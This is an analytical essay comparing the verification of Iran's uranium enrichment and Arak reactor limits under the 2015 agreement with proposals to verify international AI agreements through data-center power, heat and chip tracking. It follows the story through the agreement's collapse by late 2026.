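A plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year needs little power. In *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, Habib (2007) considers 1,000 Pakistani P-2 centrifuges, which could produce 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year. They would draw about 200 kW and take up about 500 square meters. At 350 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU), the plant would be inefficient by modern standards, but it would still use no more electricity than a mid-sized commercial building. Kemp writes that such a plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator.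 A plant powered that way would not appear in the power grid's records.

Other signals are weak too. The pipes and centrifuges run below atmospheric pressure, so leaks draw air in and very little uranium escapes for inspectors to sample. Habib calculates that the motors' magnetic fields would be detectable 0.5 to 3 km away without shielding, but only within a few hundred meters if each motor had a 10-mm-thick aluminum casing. According to a document in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, American analysts searched intercepted phone calls for the sound of centrifuges in the background but had found no convincing evidence.

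### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, publicly identified the Natanz site in August 2002, and commercial satellite pictures of the site became useful once people knew where it was. Habib cites the case to show that satellites are of little use for finding a centrifuge plant until another source indicates roughly where to look.

Fordow was harder to see because Iran built it inside a mountain. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the site, which their intelligence agencies had been watching. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Habib assumes that a P-2 centrifuge draws 200 watts. At that rate, Fordow's centrifuges would have drawn about 0.6 MW.

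People and intelligence work exposed both plants, and neither discovery is known to have depended on electricity use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

### A literal megawatt limit at Arak

The Iran agreement contained one limit in megawatts, on a research reactor that Iran had been building at Arak. The original 40 MW design would have run on natural uranium and could have made plutonium, the other material used in nuclear bombs. Paragraph 2 of Annex I required Iran to redesign the reactor so that its power would not exceed 20 MW.

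These megawatts measure heat, not electricity. A research reactor uses some electricity to run its pumps and instruments, but that amount is a poor guide to its output. The heat is a much better guide because it comes from splitting atoms, and each split releases nearly the same energy, about 3.2 × 10^−11 joules. Producing one megawatt of heat for one day, or 8.64 × 10^10 joules, takes about 2.7 × 10^21 splits.

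Some of the neutrons that each split releases enter uranium-238 and turn it into plutonium. In a reactor burning natural uranium, about 0.85 plutonium atoms form for every atom split. That gives about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day:

plutonium = heat in megawatts × days at full power × 0.9 grams

The original Arak reactor, running at full power for three quarters of the year, would have made 40 MW × 274 days × 0.9 grams per megawatt-day, or about 9.9 kg of plutonium. That is more than one bomb's worth a year, based on the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg. The IAEA applies extra checks to research reactors above 25 MW because a natural-uranium reactor of that power, running every day of the year, would make 8.2 kg.

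Halving the power would have halved the plutonium, but the redesign's change of fuel would have cut it more. The new reactor was to use uranium enriched to as much as 3.67%. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and uranium at 3.67% has about 26. With roughly a fifth as much uranium-238 to absorb neutrons, each megawatt makes roughly a fifth as much plutonium. By this rough scaling, the two changes together would have reduced the yearly total to about 1 kg. A heat limit alone therefore does not determine how much plutonium a reactor makes. The negotiators also specified the fuel and required Iran to send the spent fuel abroad.

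Inspectors can measure a reactor's heat without relying on the operator's figures. The cooling water carries nearly all of it away, so they can attach instruments to the cooling pipes and calculate

heat = flow of water × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

If 480 kg of water pass through the reactor each second and leave 10°C warmer, the reactor is producing 20 MW. At the same flow, a 15°C rise means it is producing 30 MW. Inspectors can also count neutrons outside the core, and the spent fuel contains a record of how much energy the reactor has released.

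A reactor's actual heat output has to be measured because it can exceed the design rating. Podvig describes two Soviet production reactors whose power was raised after they were built, one from about 40 to 100 MW and the other from 100 to about 250 MW.

Heat can help locate a reactor from a distance, but it is not always reliable. In a 1945 letter quoted in Bukharin's article on Cold War intelligence, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, warned that clouds of steam from cooling towers would reveal the planned plutonium plant. The government moved the site beside a lake, where plentiful cold water made the towers unnecessary.

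The Arak limit was never really tested. Iran removed the old reactor's core and filled it with concrete, but the rebuilt reactor had not started up when Israel bombed it in June 2025.

### Finding a data center by its power and heat

A large data center is as conspicuous as a diffusion plant. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW).

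Data centers of different power levels look different mostly because of their cooling equipment. At 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, a data center usually has tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. At 1 MW, the owner can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 100 kW, the installation fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

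The 10 MW threshold stays the same as chips improve, so a site below it can do more computing. At 250 Rubin chips per megawatt, a 10 MW site has the 8-bit speed of about 22,000 H100s and could perform 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. It could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 16 hours. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in the recent proposals, would take it nearly two years. Satellites are therefore much better suited to enforcing a high limit than a low one.

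A developer could also spread a large run over several small sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, linked to train one model. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They expect this kind of training to become practical, and they think a government willing to break a treaty would accept a 30% increase in cost. They also point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more of electricity, so a state could power hidden sites without using the public grid.

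All these figures rest on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide the sites. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot fully rule out a secret data center with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s' worth of chips, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Baker and colleagues suggest that a violator might build underground, inside what looks like another kind of facility, or underwater. An underwater data center would release its heat into the surrounding water, much as Kurchatov used a lake for cooling.

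### Separating AI from other users of power

Utility records can help distinguish AI data centers from most commercial buildings, because AI chips tend to draw power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But other data centers, cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and many factories also draw power steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide in 2023, and 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some as large as 500 MW. Getting the records also requires the utility's cooperation, and a government that wanted to hide a data center could alter or withhold them, much as the Soviet Union classified its power supply in the Urals.

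Shared sites make the problem worse. If the owner of a 500 MW cryptocurrency mine replaced 10 MW of mining machines with AI chips, the site's total power use would not change. If the owner added the chips instead, the total would rise by only 2%, far less than the error in Reeves's estimate. An inspector would have to subtract the power used for everything else, as the CIA's economic analysts did in the Urals, and a small error in that figure would produce a large error in the remainder.

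Power readings are easier to interpret when AI chips are kept in buildings of their own, because the readings then reflect only the chips and the equipment that supports them. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt the approach of Scher and colleagues, in which governments gather the chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors could also avoid data centers that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart, using 2024 figures, estimate that these use more than 80% of data-center power, and some of them run classified government networks that no state would open to a rival. If other checks failed, someone could cut the power to every chip in a facility from one point.

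Even in a separate building, power shows only roughly what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues think power readings may help distinguish training a model from running one, but are too coarse to establish whether a developer has broken a rule. They would use power meters and other sensors to cross-check the computing a developer declares. They consider satellite and infrared images a supplement to stronger methods of finding hidden sites, such as whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence.

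The history of Natanz and Fordow supports that ranking. A frontier AI project also involves many people who might disclose it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that the number of people involved could fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### Following the machines and the uranium

The Iran negotiators tried to keep machines and uranium from reaching any secret centrifuge plant, rather than relying on inspectors to find it. The IAEA was to count rotor tubes and, for 25 years, monitor the uranium concentrate that Iran produced or imported. To make one bomb's worth of uranium a year, a secret plant would have needed centrifuges and about six tonnes of natural uranium, and Iran would have had to divert both without the inspectors noticing.

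Iran's imports of certain nuclear-related goods went through a separate check. Under the UN Security Council's resolution, a country that wanted to sell Iran these goods had to submit a proposal. The Joint Commission normally had 20 working days to make a recommendation, which took effect unless the Council rejected it within five more working days. For some permitted projects, including the work at Arak, suppliers also had to be able to verify where Iran used the goods and for what purpose.

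Scher and Thiergart recommend a similar approach for AI, tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centers. They count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips. Kemp argues that almost any state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled materials, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make leading AI chips now and probably will not be able to for several years.

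Chip tracking has no equivalent to monitoring uranium supplies. Iran needed tonnes of uranium, which comes from a small number of mines and mills. The main input to training is data, which developers can copy, so if they used unregistered chips, the only bulk supply inspectors could watch would be electricity. A small site would not need enough electricity to attract attention.

Tracking new chips also doesn't locate those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments controlled all new chips, they would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. Power and heat would be most useful in that first search, because they could reveal large sites that owners had not declared.

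### Which case a data center resembles

The three cases can be compared by how much one megawatt can produce in a year:

| Facility | Output from one megawatt in a year | Highest figure divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion plant | 1,000–3,500 SWU | 3.5 |
| Centrifuge plant | 25,000–175,000 SWU | 7 |
| Reactor burning natural uranium | About 0.33 kg of plutonium | Close to 1 |
| Data center with Rubin chips | 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 8.5 |

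The low diffusion figure combines Reeves's corrected power estimate with Podvig's figure for 1957, and the low centrifuge figure is for Habib's P-2. The reactor's power is given in megawatts of heat, and the others' in megawatts of electricity. The data-center range assumes 40% utilization and reflects only differences in number format.

A data center is least like the reactor at Arak. A reactor releases a fixed amount of energy for each atom it splits, so inspectors who know its fuel can estimate its plutonium production fairly accurately from its heat output. No comparable law fixes the energy a chip needs per operation in practice, and manufacturers keep reducing it.

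A large data center most resembles a diffusion plant. Outsiders can find it from its power lines and cooling equipment, and can probably estimate its power use to within 10 or 20%. They cannot tell from power use alone how much computing it does. Inspectors would have more information than the CIA had, because manufacturers publish the speed and power use of most leading chips, but someone would have to go inside to see which chips the building holds.

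Owners can also replace the machines without changing the building, as the Soviet Union did when it put centrifuges in its diffusion halls. AI chips improve more slowly. If their performance per watt rises 40% a year, matching the Soviet gain would take nine or ten years. Inspectors who checked the chips every year would have time to adjust the limit, but those who only read the electricity meter would underestimate capacity, as happened in 1964.

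A data center below about 10 MW resembles a small centrifuge plant, which is hard to find from outside regardless of how its owner uses it. Inspectors could enforce a megawatt limit on large sites partly from a distance, but they would have to track the chips to keep developers from moving the same work to many small sites.

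## Is there a number of megawatts that marks danger?

Even if inspectors could measure every data center's power exactly, governments would still have to decide how many megawatts to allow. The Iran negotiators chose enrichment limits that would keep Iran at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb. Governments could calculate a power limit for AI the same way if they knew how much computation it takes to make a dangerous model, but nobody knows. Even for enrichment, where the quantity was known, this method produced a limit far too low for a country to fuel its own power reactors.

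### A reactor needs more enrichment than a bomb

A 1,300 MW power reactor uses about 25 tonnes of 3.75% enriched fuel a year. In their Washington Institute paper, Heinonen and Henderson estimate that making this fuel takes 120,000 separative work units (SWU), about 24 times the 5,000 needed for a bomb. A plant limited to one bomb's worth of enrichment a year would be almost useless for nuclear power. At 5,060 SWU a year, Natanz would have needed nearly 24 years to make one year's fuel for such a reactor.

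No ceiling on capacity can allow a full civilian program and still rule out a bomb. With 120,000 SWU a year and only the permitted 300 kg stockpile, Iran could have finished the enrichment for a bomb in about 14 days. A plant that size would probably also have tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which would cut the time to about three days, plus the weeks needed to re-pipe the cascades.

The interim agreement of November 2013 required Iran's later program to be "consistent with practical needs" (Arms Control Association), but the two sides disagreed about what Iran needed. In July 2014, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei said that the West wanted Iran to accept 10,000 SWU, while his officials said it needed 190,000 (The Iran Primer, *Latest on Nuke Talks*, 2014). A week later, a quasi-official Iranian website published a calculation behind the larger number. By that calculation, Bushehr, Iran's only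 power reactor, needed 190,738 SWU a year, and the Tehran research reactor needed 830 (The Iran Primer, *Iran's Practical Nuclear Needs*).

Outside experts thought Bushehr needed only about 100,000 SWU. King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) calls Khamenei's figure odd because it was too high for Bushehr alone and too low for the 5 to 20 reactors that Iranian officials hoped to build. Iranian officials seem to have used a hexafluoride unit for their centrifuges, which may explain part of the gap between 190,000 and the outside estimate. If they also used that unit for Khamenei's figure, 190,000 would be about 129,000 ordinary SWU.

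The negotiators could set this dispute aside because Iran did not need to make Bushehr's fuel yet. Russia's contract required it to supply the fuel until 2021, and to continue after that unless Iran chose not to renew. Khamenei had also said that Iran might not need the larger capacity for another two or even five years, which IPS News read as leaving room to postpone the increase.

Outside experts had suggested ways to do that. A Princeton team, which included a former Iranian negotiator and a former White House science official, proposed a small enrichment capacity for research-reactor fuel at first and a larger one for power reactors later (Arms Control Association's *Two-Stage Proposal for Limiting Iran's Uranium Enrichment Program*). Two other expert papers, described by Al-Monitor (2014), would have let Iran keep developing better centrifuges so that it could expand enrichment when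 the deal expired.

The final agreement followed the same approach. It held Iran to 5,060 centrifuges for ten years, left imported reactor fuel out of the stockpile cap, and let capacity grow afterwards. Iran kept its larger goal. In October 2015 Khamenei told the government to plan for 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years, a deadline just before the stockpile cap was due to end. Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, calculate that this would be enough for about 47 bombs a year at 4,000 SWU each. At the 5,360 SWU calculated earlier for a significant quantity, it would be enough for about 35. President Obama, quoted by the Bipartisan Policy Center, admitted that by years 13 to 15 breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero".

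The limit of 5,060 centrifuges therefore worked only while another country made Iran's reactor fuel. Iran had reasons to dislike relying on foreign fuel. It owned 10% of Eurodif, a European enrichment company, but was refused a share of the output, and in 2009 it could not buy fuel for its Tehran reactor.

A country with few data centers could similarly buy AI services from abroad. But the United States and China are the main suppliers, so if both accepted a low cap, no one could make up the shortfall. They could postpone building new data centers, as Iran postponed its larger plant, but people already rely on the existing ones.

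### The thresholds in the 2025 draft agreement

Deriving a power limit requires an amount of computation equivalent to the uranium needed for one bomb. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has three thresholds that could serve. Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP, post-training (further training of an existing model) is banned above 10^23 FLOP, and training runs are banned above 10^24 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten list the same three values in their July 2026 review.

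*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses these values too and describes its numbers as guesses. The director of the treaty's agency could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's Executive Council approved it. The treaty also counts an operation on short numbers as a full operation, so a developer could not fit a larger run under the limit by switching from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic.

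### How long a data center would need

The time a site needs to reach a threshold is

time = threshold ÷ (megawatts × 1.75 × 10^18 FLOP/s)

The last figure is the output of one megawatt of Rubin chips in the earlier example, with 250 chips running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. The table also includes 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in the other recent proposals.

| Threshold | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1,000 MW |
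|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 6 seconds |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 1.6 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| 10^24 FLOP (training ban) | 16 hours | 1.6 hours | 10 minutes |
| 10^27 FLOP (highest proposed ban) | 1.8 years | 66 days | 6.6 days |

NVIDIA's specifications for a 100 MW site give almost the same result for the training ban. Such a site would have 40,000 Rubin chips, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in 1.7 hours at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

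The shortest times are not realistic, because a developer could not efficiently spread such a small run over 250,000 chips.

But even 16 hours leaves inspectors little time to respond. The annotated treaty suggests that inspectors be able to reach any monitored site within 12 hours from an international airport. If they left the airport just as a prohibited run began and took the full 12 hours, a 10 MW site could finish the run about four hours after they arrived, and a 100 MW site could finish it more than ten hours before they arrived. So the draft by Scher and colleagues depends on monitoring the chips continuously and switching off any that inspectors cannot verify.

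The draft does rely on slowness to limit what unmonitored chips can do. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside a monitored site, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization they would need five years, or half that in 8-bit arithmetic. This closely resembles a breakout calculation, but it allows only about 16 kilowatts of capacity.

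One can also start from a warning time and work out the power limit:

permitted power = threshold ÷ (warning time in years × 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP per megawatt-year)

A cap that gave a year's warning of a 10^24 FLOP run would limit a country to 18 kW in total, enough for four or five Rubin chips. For a 10^27 FLOP run, the limit would be 18 MW. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centers worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, more than 1,600 times that limit. If a month's warning of the larger run were enough, the limit would rise to about 220 MW, still less than 1% of the world total.

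AI therefore has the same problem as reactor fuel, but on a larger scale. If the 30 GW ran only H100s, at a kilowatt each, the chips could do about 750 runs of 10^27 FLOP in a year, whereas a plant that fuels one reactor could make material for about 24 bombs. A power limit that kept AI services running would give almost no warning, and getting a year's warning would mean shutting down nearly all of them.

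### How this differs from breakout time

Time to threshold and breakout time are each an amount of work divided by the rate at which machines can do it. Both leave out much of what a violator would have to do. Breakout time excludes building the weapon, and time to threshold excludes preparing the data, failed attempts and any training after the main run.

Experts roughly agree on how much enrichment work a bomb requires. Chin and Lincy use 4,000 separative work units (SWU), and Holdren's figures for a crude gun-type bomb imply about 10,000, or 2.5 times as much. By contrast, the thresholds in proposed bans on AI training runs differ by a factor of 1,000.

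The 10^24 FLOP threshold also does not mark the point where models become dangerous. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it. MIRI set the limit below the most capable current models as a precaution, though it does not consider even those dangerous in the sense that matters for the treaty. A country with 25 kg of uranium-235 in weapons-grade form has enough material for a bomb, while a developer that passes 10^24 FLOP may have only an ordinary model.

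MIRI explains that nobody can yet calculate a danger point because researchers cannot tell from a model's loss which dangerous abilities it will have. They can predict how loss will fall as they add computation, but only if algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares this to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. That is a good reason for a low limit if one accepts that there is a cliff, but it supports a limit of 10^23 or 10^25 about as well as 10^24.

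The computation needed for a given AI capability also keeps falling, unlike the separative work needed for a bomb. If it falls threefold a year, a limit that gives 12 months' warning now would give four months' warning a year from now. If chips also became 40% more efficient, the same limit in megawatts would give less than three months' warning. MIRI expects its treaty to take one or two years to come into force, which is another reason the treaty starts with a low threshold.

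### Freezing power at today's level

Supporters of a power cap can reply that a limit does not have to mark the point where danger begins. The annotated treaty cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A 149-kiloton warhead was still dangerous, but the cap made larger ones harder to develop. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads, which was not a safe number either.

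A freeze is the simplest limit of this kind, because the parties only have to measure what each has on an agreed date. But the date matters a lot. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. By its count, computing capacity at the largest site has grown even faster, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. If talks took ten months, the largest site's power capacity might double before the freeze began. Each side would also have a reason to build quickly before then.

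Under a freeze, both countries could promise not to add to their AI power supply, and inspectors could check this fairly well at large sites. A freeze would suit people who worry about gradual harms such as job losses. MIRI notes that even a small improvement on today's models could matter for these people, so today's level is a sensible place to stop.

But a freeze on megawatts would not stop models from improving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that even a ceiling on training computation below what developers commonly use would not pause AI, because data and algorithms would still get better. A freeze also would not guarantee that today's capacity is safe, because it would leave gigawatt sites in place, and each could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a week.

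Iran's interim freeze did not guarantee safety either, but governments could calculate how much warning it gave them, which nobody can do for a freeze on AI. Iran's freeze kept breakout time at two to three months, which the United States accepted while the talks continued but not for the long-term agreement.

Gan's model of a pause estimates how long a country would need to catch up with a rival whose progress has stopped. This time is a partial substitute for a danger threshold, since it can be calculated without knowing what makes an AI model dangerous. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later, because computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause. If the two countries had equal computing power, it would need 4.4 months at the start of the pause.

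A freeze on megawatts would lengthen these times. If capacity grew only through a 40% yearly gain in chip efficiency, it would double in about two years instead of six months. Two governments that mainly fear each other might agree to a freeze for that delay alone.

It would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, who fear what either country might build. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer models may well have used more. A freeze at that level would allow runs 500 times as large as the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

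## What kept the enrichment limits in place and what ended them

Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years, but it kept to the agreement's main limits for only about three and a half years. Its reasons for accepting the limits and later abandoning them had little to do with how well the limits measured enrichment.

### The bargain and its expiry dates

Iran accepted the limits in exchange for sanctions relief. Neither side wanted to go first, so they agreed to act at the same time. Under EEAS's *Annex 5 Implementation Plan*, relief would start on the day the IAEA verified that Iran had taken the required nuclear steps. The IAEA verified this on 16 January 2016, and the UN Security Council then ended seven earlier resolutions on Iran.

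Almost everything in the bargain had an end date. The table combines the limits already described with the sanctions dates from Chin and Lincy and the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

| Date | What was due to happen |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2016 | The limits and the first sanctions relief begin |
| October 2020 | UN restrictions on arms sales end |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on missile transfers end, and a second round of sanctions relief begins |
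| 18 October 2025 | The UN resolution ends, along with the procedure for restoring UN sanctions |
| January 2026 | The limit of 5,060 IR-1s ends |
| January 2029 | The limit on newer centrifuges ends |
| January 2031 | The caps on the stockpile and the enrichment level end |

Sanctions could be restored through a procedure known as snapback. A country that accused another of breaking the agreement first went through the dispute process in paragraph 36 of the text, which USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015) reproduces. If that failed, the country could notify the Security Council, which then had 30 days to vote. According to a United Nations (2025) document, the Council would vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted, and they would return if it failed. Russia and China can normally veto sanctions on Iran, but under snapback a veto could only bring sanctions back, and any permanent member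 could cast one.

Iran had no equivalent way to punish the other side. If a government restored its own sanctions, Iran could complain and then stop observing its limits, but it could not make anyone trade with it. The snapback procedure was due to lapse more than five years before the stockpile cap, so the other countries would have had no quick way to penalize a violation in the last years of the agreement.

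### Compliance, withdrawal and breach

While all seven countries were in the agreement, Iran kept to the limits on centrifuges and enrichment level and had no nuclear material at Fordow, according to a UN report reproduced by Iran Watch.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. The other five powers stayed in. But the sanctions also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran, so most of the trade Iran had expected disappeared even though Europe had not restored its own nuclear sanctions. In February 2019, the IAEA still found Iran within the limits.

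Iran then abandoned the limits one at a time. In May 2019 it announced that it would stop observing some of its commitments and gave the other parties 60 days to provide relief. In July the IAEA confirmed that Iran had exceeded both the 300 kg stockpile cap and the 3.67% ceiling. In November Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow, and in January 2020 it declared that it would no longer observe any limit on capacity, enrichment level or stockpile. By September 2020 it had about ten times the permitted amount of enriched uranium.

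According to the blog post *Negotiating On Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), Iran explained the increases as a response to the US withdrawal and was willing to return to the agreement's terms. Iran could have reversed some of the breaches by shipping out or diluting the extra uranium, but its engineers would have kept what they learned from running better centrifuges in larger cascades.

In February 2021 Iran cut back the IAEA's access, and that year the agency largely lost its ability to monitor centrifuge manufacturing. In April, days after sabotage at Natanz, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. The IAEA estimates Iran's stock of 60% uranium at 440.9 kg, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). One bomb takes about 42 kg, so this is enough for ten, the same number that IAEA director general Rafael Grossi gave. Iran's total stock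 of enriched uranium was about 9.9 tonnes, nearly 50 times what the agreement allowed.

Enriching 42 kg of uranium from 60% to 90% takes only about 120 separative work units (SWU). The 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges allowed in 2015 could do that in about nine days, not counting the time to set up the cascades. Restoring the centrifuge limit without removing the 60% uranium would have brought back hardly any of the one-year warning time.

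### Strikes, sanctions and war

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran responded by closing the bombed sites to inspectors.

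Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025, 51 days before it was due to lapse. UN sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China rejected the move. According to the encyclopedia article *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Iran announced on 18 October that the agreement was over. Snapback worked as its drafters intended, because no veto could stop it. But it punished Iran for exceeding the limits, and by then it gave Iran little reason to accept them again.

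The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a 14-paragraph memorandum, whose terms appear in the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Iran repeated that it would never acquire nuclear weapons, and the two sides agreed that, at a minimum, it would dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. In return, the United States promised to end all sanctions. They left enrichment to a final deal, which they hoped to negotiate within 60 days.

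The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after the two sides announced the memorandum. By mid-July they were back in open conflict, according to the Times of Oman's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026). The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal.

In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely because both can veto it. The snapback procedure had prevented a veto from blocking action, but that procedure no longer exists.

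By early December 2026 there was still no agreed limit on Iranian enrichment and almost no inspection. Trump had said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal, and he had told Vice President Vance to turn to domestic issues (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). Iran had told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack. Since June 2025, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power reactor. They didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained uranium. They had seen vehicles coming and going at the tunnels where Iran probably keeps its most enriched uranium.

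Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) quoted Iran's foreign minister as saying on 6 December that the path of diplomacy was not closed. The same day, Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) reported Iran's position that no binding instrument limits enrichment to 3%. Iran is right that the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling. The 3.67% limit came from the 2015 agreement and lapsed when that agreement ended.

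### What the same limits would achieve in 2026

Negotiators could write the 2015 limits into a new agreement, but the Carnegie Endowment (2021) already argued that this would no longer give anything like the original confidence. *Coming Up Short*, the post whose method the earlier breakout calculations use, quantified the loss in May 2026.

The post has no byline, but it is almost certainly by Matthew Sharp. Its author mentions having written a recent *Foreign Affairs* article with Nate Swanson, and *Negotiating On Iran’s Nuclear Program* credits that article to Sharp and Swanson.

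*Coming Up Short* changes two inputs from the 2015 case. Iran's newer machines do about 6 SWU a year each, not 1, and in 2025 Iran was installing about six cascades a month, compared with the two a month that Sharp assumes for 2015. With 170 machines in each cascade, the capacity added every month is

6 cascades × 170 machines × 6 SWU = 6,120 SWU a year

Iran could add more enrichment capacity in one month than the agreement had allowed it in total. In the 2015 case, the monthly addition was 340 SWU a year of capacity, one-eighteenth as much.

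| Situation | Time to make one bomb's worth of uranium |
|---|---|
| Interim freeze, early 2015 | 2–3 months |
| Iran agreement in force | About 12 months |
| 2015 limits restored in 2026 | 4–5 months |
| All centrifuges and enriched uranium removed in 2026 | 6–7 months |

The last two rows apply only if Iran has already given up its 60% and 20% uranium. Even a deal that left Iran with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium would provide only about half the warning that the 2015 agreement did. Sharp points out that negotiators couldn't make up the difference with stricter limits on either, because both would already be at zero.

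One can see why from a slightly simpler version of the sum. If Iran starts with nothing and adds r SWU a year of capacity every month, then after t months its machines have done

work = r × t² ÷ 24

The two stages of enrichment take 4,700 + 1,000 = 5,700 SWU, so t = √(24 × 5,700 ÷ 6,120) = 4.7 months. Sharp gets a longer time because the post counts machines only from the month after Iran installs them and allows nearly two months for the second stage. Because the time depends on a square root, halving the installation rate from six cascades a month to three lengthens it only from 4.7 months to 6.7. The warning time would return to a year only if Iran could install no more than about one cascade a month.

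The estimates depend heavily on how many centrifuges Iran has in storage and how fast it can make more. Sharp assumes it has enough to keep installing six cascades a month. But some of those it installed in 2025 may have come from a stock it has since used up or lost, strikes have damaged its factories, and it may be short of raw materials. If Iran can't keep up that pace, a breakout would take longer. It would also take about a fifth longer if the newer machines did only 4 SWU, as the lowest estimate suggests. Sharp replies that a government would need near-perfect knowledge of Iran's stocks and factories to rely on these delays, and that nobody has had it since 2021. *If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?* (Tucker, 2026) lists hidden centrifuges among the obstacles inspectors would face.

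Iran had learned to build better centrifuges and install them quickly. In *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (2026), Sharp and Swanson write that this knowledge "cannot be bombed away". A limit on installed centrifuges doesn't remove it either. The 2015 restrictions on research and manufacturing slowed the learning somewhat, but they ended along with the other limits.

The Washington Institute proposes that a new deal ban all enrichment research, including computer simulations and work at universities. That could stop Iran from learning much more, if inspectors could enforce it. But they would find it much harder to check simulations than to count centrifuges, and Iran's engineers would still have the knowledge they already gained.

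### Did the limits fail?

*Why U.S. Negotiations with Iran Failed*, in the Alexander Hamilton Society's journal, argues that the agreement was one of a series of policies that treated the symptoms of Iran's behavior but not its causes, and that Iran kept moving toward a weapon until the United States bombed its plants in June 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) calls the agreement effective and verifiable, and blames its end on a president who left while Iran was complying. The Hoover Institution's *The JCPOA was flawed, but it bought time* (2026) takes a position between the two.

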